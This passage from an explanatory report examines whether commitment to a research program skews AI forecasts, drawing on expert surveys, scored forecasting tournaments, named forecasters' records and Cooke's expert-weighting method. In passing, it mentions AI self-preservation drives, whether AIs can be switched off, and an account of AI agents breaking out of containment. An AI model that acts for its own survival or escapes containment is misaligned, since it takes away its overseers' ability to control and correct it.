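| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so that group probably had only seven people. If answers varied as much within each group as in the whole sample, the real gap between safety researchers and academics on the first statement could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of a point to two points. Most of the safety researchers also came from the fellowship program that funded the survey.

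People who build machine learning systems for a living were less confident in machine learning than safety researchers were. We would expect the opposite if commitment to machine learning made people overrate it. Safety researchers have a stake of their own, since their work is more urgent if existing methods can produce AGI. But people who already believe this also have more reason to go into safety research.

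Field suggests that skeptics may simply be unfamiliar with the arguments. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like their own survival. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Worried people are also more likely to read about the subject. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear difference in their effects. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result gives little reason to think a brief explanation would resolve the disagreement.

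### The 2023 survey of AI authors

Much larger surveys exist, but they are less useful for comparing camps. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues received responses from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those they contacted. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

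Grace and colleagues asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, but their demographic comparisons use other categories, such as region, experience, and academia or industry. They come closest to comparing camps when they compare conferences. Authors from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample, which also included authors from AAAI's own conference and another with a strong tradition of symbolic research. But because the full sample includes the NeurIPS and ICML authors, this comparison would understate any difference between them and the other respondents.

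The differences between other groups were mostly modest:

- People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than everyone else.
- Academics and industry researchers both gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power.
- Those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little.

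One table in the paper shows a much larger gap between people who had thought more about advanced AI and those who had thought less, but the table is inconsistent with the medians reported alongside it. Grace and colleagues also warn that concern may lead people to think about the subject, rather than the reverse.

Researchers with long experience were slightly less concerned. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. Many of these veterans started out when neural networks were unpopular, but the comparison doesn't show which research program they had joined.

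Question wording affected forecasts more than any of these group divisions did. Respondents asked to name the year with a 50% chance of human-level machines gave answers equivalent to 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those asked for probabilities at fixed dates. Grace and colleagues got a combined forecast of 2047 when they asked about automating every task and 2116 when they asked about automating every occupation. Comparing one camp's answers in one survey with another camp's answers in a different survey could therefore produce a large gap even if the camps agreed.

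Newer results still do not show what researchers in different camps expect. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys differ in wording and sample, and both questions concern what researchers want. A researcher could want slower progress whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%.

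### How well researchers know one another's views

Researchers may also be wrong about what their colleagues expect. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested this in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can work with human language. They ran their survey in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and analyzed answers from 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. Each person agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then estimated what percentage of the others would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40%.

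A large majority of respondents disagreed that scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field, given the computing power and data that could exist this century. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues would agree. They split almost evenly on whether some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure based on linguistic theory, and underestimated how many others would think so. They also underestimated how many others would see a need for strong assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems.

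Respondents most often chose the design of problems and tasks as the most influential source of advances over the next ten years, but they expected their colleagues to choose hardware and data scaling. Michael and colleagues point out that researchers learn about their field partly through social media and talks, where prominent or controversial people get more attention. A researcher who thought linguistic structure was essential may therefore have felt more outnumbered than they were.

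The sample may explain part of the apparent misjudgment. Of the respondents, 73% were academics and 58% were in the United States. If supporters of scaling in industry were less likely to respond, scaling had more support than the survey found, and their colleagues' guesses about that support were more accurate than they seem. A view's popularity is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Language models now perform most of the tasks this field studied without representations designed by linguists, so the minority view on scaling looks much stronger than it did in 2022.

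Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found a similar error on a different subject. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems would have subjective experience, meaning that they would perceive or feel things from their own point of view. Both groups gave a median year of 2050 for a 50% chance. Both also tended to guess that other people's forecasts were earlier than the real medians. But each group judged its own members accurately when the question fixed the probability and asked for a year, so researchers do not always misjudge their colleagues.

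Both studies measured whether people knew how common or how early a prediction was, which is only part of understanding a rival camp. A researcher could know how many colleagues believe in scaling and still have only a crude idea of why they believe it. In the 2023 survey, about 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues did not specify whose concerns they meant, so respondents may have been thinking of the public rather than other researchers. A better test would ask skeptics and safety researchers to answer as a typical member of the other group would, then compare their guesses with that group's real answers.

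### Why a gap does not show who is wrong

If two camps forecast the same 100 events, and one gives them an average probability of 70% while the other gives 20%, at least one camp's average must be wrong by 25 percentage points or more. This is certain before any outcomes are known, because the averages are 50 points apart and so the two errors must add up to at least 50. The outcomes are still needed to find out which camp is wrong by that much. If 45% of the events happen, both are, with one average 25 points too high and the other 25 points too low.

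Forecasts on a single question, such as whether scaling will produce AGI, are weaker evidence of bias. Forecasts of 70% and 20% are both compatible with either outcome, and each may be reasonable given what the forecaster knows. Agreement ratings like those in Field's survey are even harder to check, because "agree" could mean a probability of 60% or 95%.

A large gap between the camps' forecasts does not show that commitment caused it, even if one camp turns out to be badly wrong. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, half believe that existing methods can produce AGI. If 10% of the believers and 2% of the doubters go into safety research, the safety camp will have 50 believers and 10 doubters, so 83% of its members will be believers, compared with 48% of the remaining students. This selection effect produces a gap of 35 percentage points without anyone changing their mind. The Longitudinal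 Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly, could help to separate selection from the effects of commitment if its organizers also recorded when each person joined a camp.

Researchers within the same camp also disagree a lot. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that even colleagues with much the same background and evidence often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Field's numbers fit this. On whether existing methods can produce AGI, safety researchers and academics differed by 1.17 points on average, but given the spread of answers, two respondents picked at random would typically differ by about 1.3.

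## Scored forecasts about AI progress

AI has advanced quickly enough since 2022 to settle many forecasts within a few years. Most forecasters expected too little progress, and those who expected the most usually predicted it too early. Organizers have seldom recorded which research program each forecaster favored, so understanding the dispute over scaling also requires looking at individual critics and advocates.

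### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasting AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of one of these subjects. The others were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions, mostly about world politics. The organizers' paper for the Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, scores the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

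Four of those questions asked how well AI would do on standard tests. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
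| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each result as a yes-or-no event, these forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

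The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, much like the specialists in Tichy's technology surveys. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The experts' better record on AI may come more from a habit of expecting progress in their own subject than from special insight into neural networks.

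Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

The organizers also hoped to learn whose views on human extinction deserve more trust. They compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with that person's estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. So far, then, accuracy on the questions from 2022 to 2025 is of little help in judging whether someone's fear of AI is well founded. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters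 gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

### The LEAP panel

Since June 2025, the same institute has run LEAP, the panel that questions the same people repeatedly. Its members include computer scientists, AI company staff, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters, and the organizers put the same questions to members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so carelessness is less likely to explain their errors than it would be in a quick questionnaire.

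The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives panelists' forecasts, made in late 2025, of the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The jump was smaller than the percentages suggest, but the median expert had still expected it to take about five years.

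The evaluation organization METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey on April 20, 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

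The panelists, including the superforecasters who had underrated AI in 2022, did respond to such surprises. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale for superforecasters and 0.20 for experts. The superforecasters had started lower and nearly caught up. They also gave a slightly earlier median date for AGI, 2047 compared with 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

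LEAP's first three waves give little evidence that economists are more skeptical about AI progress than AI company staff. The organizers compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than chance would produce. But occupation is a poor proxy for research program, because a computer scientist may be for or against scaling.

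### A famous problem in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven problems. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow.

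A median date of 2054 means a 50% chance by then, which works out to only about 4% by September 2026 if the chance is the same every year. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had assumed that solving hard problems with known answers would be much easier for AI than finding something new.

Seventeen people forecast the same event on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). Their median date was December 2035, and they gave about a one-in-four chance of it happening before 2030. Their forecast was closer than the AI researchers', although their question was stricter, since it requires the AI to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the proof after peer review.

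The survey result fits poorly with the theory that commitment makes scientists overrate their own program. People who publish at the leading AI conferences mostly work on neural networks, yet the median respondent's forecast of what neural networks would do was 28 years too late.

### People who expected fast progress

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that things company leaders said would take six months took six to 18. This conclusion suits Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but Todd was also among those who underestimated progress.

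AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024. Most were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If strong belief in fast progress inflates short-run forecasts, this group's forecasts should have been too high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found instead that the respondents' median forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate on several tests of AI and much too low on revenue.

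The boldest well-known forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. It described, almost month by month, how AI could automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Some of its numbers appear here beside those of the other forecasters:

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
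| Superforecasters | Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench (computer security tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
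| AI Digest respondents | Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
| AI 2027 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI 2027 | OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

Epoch AI also split the AI Digest respondents by when they expected machines to outdo people at everything. Those who said 2030 or earlier were slightly less accurate about 2025 than those who said later, but the difference could be due to chance. This may be partly because people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, who co-founded an AI company, expects AGI to take decades largely because he thinks such tests are a weak guide to it.

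Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, graded the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They calculated a "pace of progress" relative to the scenario. For example, if the scenario put an event 12 months after publication and it took 16 months, the pace is 75%. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and raised it to about 75% in July. Todd thinks events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario.

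These figures depend on choices that Lifland and Kokotajlo made themselves. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging over single predictions gave 75%. Progress on METR's task lengths was 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the curve they meant to publish, and 66% when compared with the mistaken one they did publish. They disclosed all of this and shared a spreadsheet of every prediction. Whichever choices are used, the scenario, which many readers dismissed as science fiction, was off by less than the median AI researcher's forecast, but in the opposite direction.

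### Critics and advocates by name

A fair comparison of individuals needs a rule for choosing forecasts, because otherwise the sample will contain only famous mistakes. The eight forecasts below, four from critics of scaling and four from advocates, are all public and dated, and each has a deadline that has passed and an outcome that an outsider can check.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
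| **Critics of scaling** | | |
| Gary Marcus, start of 2025 | No single system will do more than four of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2025 | Right |
| Gary Marcus, start of 2025 | 2025 "could well be" the year that major AI companies' valuations start to fall | Wrong: OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | The "next big thing" beyond deep learning will emerge between 2023 and 2027 | Right by his own count, but doubtful |
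| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | Talking agents that keep track of long-term context will be in use in 2025 | Too early, by his own count |
| **Advocates of scaling and company leaders** | | |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | Too early |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Too early |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Too early |
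| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2025 | AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 | Too early, by an outside grader's count |

The critics did better, with one clear success and one doubtful one, while the advocates of scaling had none. But eight forecasts are very few, and a different choice from Marcus's long list would change the result. The two camps also offer different kinds of forecast to choose from. Taylor, who has graded such forecasts for several years, warns in *2025 in AI predictions* that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to impress. A selection of such predictions therefore leaves out advocates of scaling who expect slower progress.

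In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That grade is fair for the advice, but headcount is a less exact test of the forecast, which was about who reads scans better. A hospital may keep its radiologists for their other work even if software reads scans well. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (August 2026) summarized a report that AI had changed the job without replacing radiologists.

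Hinton had by then spent decades working on neural networks, so his error fits the idea that commitment makes people overrate their own research program. It also shows that he knew much less about the profession than about the method.

Amodei, Altman and Musk run companies that need investors to believe in rapid progress, so it is hard to tell whether their forecasts reflect commitment to a research program or salesmanship. Of the Ledger's five settled forecasts, only Eliezer Yudkowsky's was correct. Yudkowsky, a researcher outside both camps who is best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, had bet a colleague that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

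Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of large language models, is unusual in publishing numbered forecasts with confidence levels. *Review of past predictions* lists 25 of his forecasts for 2025, 17 of them made with high confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of those 17 as correct.

This is a good record, but more than half of the 17 predictions are that something will "continue", such as AI making things up or copyright lawsuits. Mechanically predicting no change also did well in the 2022 tournament. Marcus has been less successful at predicting change. He admitted he was "flat out wrong about investors", whom he had not expected to value OpenAI at more than $150 billion. He also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast about AI and mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. According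 to Todd, Schmidt was one of the few people who saw the breakthroughs coming. This is the closest case here to a direct comparison of the two camps' forecasts, and Schmidt did better than Marcus.

In a second contest, which is still open, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, have bet on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten set tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI falls short, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it succeeds. At those odds, the chance of success must be at least 10/11, or about 91%, for Brundage to break even on average, so the bet gives a rough indication of how likely he thinks success is.

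**Brooks.** On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of predictions with dates and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he concludes that he did well but was a little too optimistic. For instance, he thought a laboratory might demonstrate, as early as 2025, a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house, but nobody has.

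Many of his predictions have the form "no earlier than" a given date, so they fail only if the technology comes early. He predicted that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities no earlier than 2028, and he will be right even if they never do. His successes therefore don't show how well he judged when things would happen. They are evidence that he was not too pessimistic about robots and cars, which was worth knowing in 2018, when many people expected both much sooner.

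Brooks also has to decide what counts as fulfilling a prediction. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he relaxes his definition of a driverless taxi to include cars that get help from remote staff, which makes his own forecast harder to satisfy. But he treats large language models as the big thing "beyond deep learning", even though he explains in the January review that they are deep neural networks with more layers. As late as 2023, he had thought the next big thing might be a mixture of neural and symbolic methods. Someone less sympathetic could score the same prediction as a failure because large language models are a form of deep learning.

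Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, now doubts that scaling up language models will lead to human-level AI. He would be the most interesting critic to score, because his career gave him strong reason to overrate these models. But his only dated forecast in the Ledger, that human-level AI is about a decade away, can't be scored yet.

### Proof checkers and the critics' reply

The critics can respond to the results in mathematics by arguing that systems using Lean succeed because they are hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI. Lean, a program that many mathematicians use, is symbolic AI in the old sense because it checks each step of a proof by fixed logical rules. A neural network can propose a proof in Lean's language, read the error messages and try again, and its developers can train it on the proofs that pass. Marcus has long argued for hybrids, and at the start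 of 2025 he predicted, with medium confidence, that they would become much more prominent.

After OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system that produced them might be a real step toward AGI, or might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a subject where a computer can check the answers. He complained that OpenAI had not revealed its procedure or how often the system failed. The procedure matters because success in mathematics is weaker evidence about law or medicine if it depends on a checker that those subjects lack.

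This falls short of a vindication. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but a person or program still has to come up with the proof, which many people expected neural networks to remain unable to do. Lenat wanted people to write down the knowledge itself, and nobody has done that here. Google DeepMind's system also solved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025 in ordinary language, so at least some of the progress didn't need a proof checker.

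The larger problem is that neither camp said beforehand what would count as a hybrid. A critic can count any network that uses a calculator as a hybrid, and an advocate of scaling can credit the same network to scaling because most of its ability came from training. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is impatient with such redefinitions. He recalls that 20 years ago even skeptical colleagues would have agreed to start worrying once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved a Millennium problem. Both have now happened, and he describes a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics deny having doubted the latest achievement and name a new one. Marcus could avoid the charge by stating now how well a system would have to do outside mathematics to change his mind.

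### Did the errors follow commitment?

If commitment were the main reason for bad forecasts about AI, advocates of scaling should have expected too much, critics too little, and people with no stake should have come closest. The forecasts fit the first two of these expectations. All four of the advocates' forecasts were too early, as their careers and companies would lead us to expect. Marcus's wrong forecasts about investors, valuations and mathematics all underrated the program he criticizes.

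Superforecasters and members of the public underestimated AI the most, even though they have no career in neural networks or symbolic AI to bias them. The researchers who expected to wait until 2054 were mostly forecasting their own program's success rather than a competitor's. Commitment might therefore explain why Marcus calls a prediction about mathematics fantasy, but so might whatever misled nearly everyone else.

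Todd suggests two possible sources of error, drawn from his own forecasts. Progress sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misjudged how test scores grow. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a model's score rise from 2% to 4% in a year may expect 6% the next year, when the score is on course to reach 8%. People on any side of the dispute can make either mistake.

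Forecasters commonly underestimated AI, mainly what it can do at a computer and what customers will pay for it. Some of their other forecasts were accurate or too high. The AI Digest respondents expected the public to worry about AI far more than it did. Brooks was too optimistic about household robots, the subject he knows best. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

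The advocates' errors need not come from commitment either. When the outcome falls between two groups' forecasts, one group will be too high and the other too low, whatever led them to their views. There may also be a selection effect, since people who already expected rapid progress were more likely to found AI companies. None of these records include forecasts that people like Amodei and Marcus made before they were committed to a position.

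### Why many questions can amount to one test

Forecasters have now answered hundreds of questions about AI, but many of the answers depend on how fast language models improve. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming and at using a computer too. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tests in the AI Digest survey rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. A forecaster's guess about that level will make them look well informed on every test if it is correct and foolish if it is too low.

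If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were independent, multiplying the probabilities in the table would give the chance of all four happening. That chance would be about 1 in 500 according to the domain experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters'. The results would then favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1.

If all four instead depend on a single trend, so that any AI good enough for the Olympiad medal also reaches the other three scores, the chance of all four is the chance of the medal. The experts put that chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, so the same results favor the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between these extremes, but probably nearer the second.

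There is a standard formula for the cases in between. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions reveal about as much about a forecaster's average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, four questions are worth 1.4 independent ones and 20 questions are worth 1.6. However many the organizers add, the total never reaches 1.7. A critic who misjudged the trend in 2024 and then failed on 20 tests has made little more than one mistake, and an advocate who passed all 20 has had little more than one success.

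Questions about revenue, robots and public opinion help because they depend less on test scores. To learn about commitment, organizers could also ask questions that overall AI progress alone can't settle. For example, before the next major result in mathematics, they could ask both camps to predict how many of a fixed set of problems the same model will solve with and without a proof checker. Faster progress would raise both numbers, but the difference between them would show which camp was right about hybrids.

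## How to weight experts by camp when forecasting AI risk

Anyone who wants a single estimate of the risk from AI has to combine forecasts from people who build AI systems, people who doubt those systems will get much further, and people who work on making them safe. A plain average gives each camp influence in proportion to its size, which has little to do with how much its members know. Past forecasts can help in choosing better weights, but much more for predictions about what AI will be able to do than for those about whether it will cause a disaster.

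### Two questions instead of one

The camps' likely errors are easier to see if the forecast has two parts. The capability question is whether current methods will produce dangerously capable AI by a given date. The catastrophe question is whether AI that capable would go on to cause a catastrophe. Leaving aside catastrophes that come about in other ways,

chance of catastrophe = chance of dangerous capability × chance of catastrophe if AI is that capable

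*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI-risk arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The two questions cover the factual and causal disputes. Organizers have to settle the definitional disputes when they write the questions, and moral disputes should not affect the probabilities.

Commitment would probably push the camps in different directions:

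| Camp | Capability question | Catastrophe question |
|---|---|---|
| Builders of large models | Too high, because a yes means their own program succeeds | Too low, because a high answer counts against their own work |
| Critics of scaling | Too low, because a yes means a rival program succeeds | No clear direction |
| Safety researchers | Too high, because their work is more urgent if the answer is yes | Too high, except perhaps among those committed to a particular safety method, who may overrate it |

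These are guesses based on each camp's incentives, and nobody has measured them, but they show how an overall figure can mislead. Suppose the right answers are 50% for capability and 10% for catastrophe given that capability, which makes the overall risk 5%. A builder who answers 70% and 5% arrives at 3.5%, and a critic of scaling who answers 20% and 10% arrives at 2%. Their overall figures are similar, although they disagree sharply about what AI will be able to do. A safety researcher who answers 70% and 20% arrives at 14%, almost three times the right figure, although neither answer is more than double the right one.

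In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) reports that the skeptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. Their final median estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were much further apart, at 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned group. Dividing each estimate by the chance of powerful AI gives roughly 0.13% and 23%, so almost all of their disagreement was about whether such AI would lead to catastrophe. A critic of scaling might share the skeptics' low overall estimate of catastrophe for a different reason.

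Experts who doubt that current methods can get that far will find the catastrophe question awkward, because they have to suppose they were wrong. Some may picture only a slightly better chatbot and give too low a probability, so the question has to describe in detail what the system can do.

### Equal votes, insiders and superforecasters

Counting every expert equally is simple, and it prevents anyone from skewing the result by adjusting weights afterward. But the forecast then depends on how many experts each camp has. If AI companies doubled their staff and the new hires shared their colleagues' views, the average risk estimate might fall even though nobody had learned anything new about the risk.

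Halving an insider's weight discards knowledge along with bias. Reviewers in Li's study of medical grants favored work close to their own, but they also judged its quality more accurately. If the organizers know the size of the bias, they should subtract it instead. A builder who says 80% and is usually 10 points too high is as useful as an unbiased one who says 70%. In forecasts of catastrophe, a rule against people with a stake would exclude safety researchers as well as builders, leaving mostly people who have thought little about the subject.

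Superforecasters have no career in AI to protect, but in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI progress even more than the domain experts did. They also resemble a camp in that many of them start from how often similar things have happened and are slow to adjust, so they are likely to be wrong together about something without precedent. They may be more useful on parts of the catastrophe question that have precedents, such as how quickly governments respond to a dangerous technology.

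### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method of weighting experts by testing them. It is also known as the Classical Model. The experts first answer calibration questions from their own field whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. In one panel for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

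Each expert gives three values: a low one with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. These values create four ranges. If the expert has judged their own uncertainty correctly, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them. With N questions, Cooke measures the mismatch as

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where pₖ is the expected share of answers in range k and sₖ is the actual share. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a T at least this large through bad luck, according to a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).

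Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. If the first expert's four ranges contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers, T is 0 and the accuracy score is 1. If the second expert's ranges contain 4, 6, 6 and 4, T is about 12.4 and the score is 0.006. The second expert was overconfident, because 8 true answers fell in the two outer ranges, where only 2 should have.

Cooke weights each expert by accuracy multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy is below a cutoff. Halving the width of an expert's ranges roughly doubles the information score, but this does little to offset poor accuracy. Even if the overconfident expert scores twice as high on information, they receive only 1.2% of the calibrated expert's weight.

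Testing experts seems worthwhile, because fewer than a third of those in 33 panels held between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate (Colson and Cooke, *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*). Experts also seem to differ in skill. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel and found that experts in the real panels differed from one another far more than luck would explain (*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, 2020).

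The weights perform well on the questions used to set them, but that is an easy test. In a better test, investigators set the weights with 80% of a panel's calibration questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to do this, and the investigators average over all of them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that Cooke's weights outperformed equal weights on this test in 26 of the 33 panels. With a larger set of panels, Cooke and colleagues found the same result in 42 of 49.

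Most of that advantage comes from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, Cooke's weights had an average accuracy score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. For single best estimates, much of the improvement comes from asking experts for ranges at all. Averaging the experts' middle values produced errors 65% larger than Cooke's weights did, and 46% larger than an equal-weight combination of their full distributions. The equal-weight combination's errors were therefore only about 13% larger than those from Cooke's weights.

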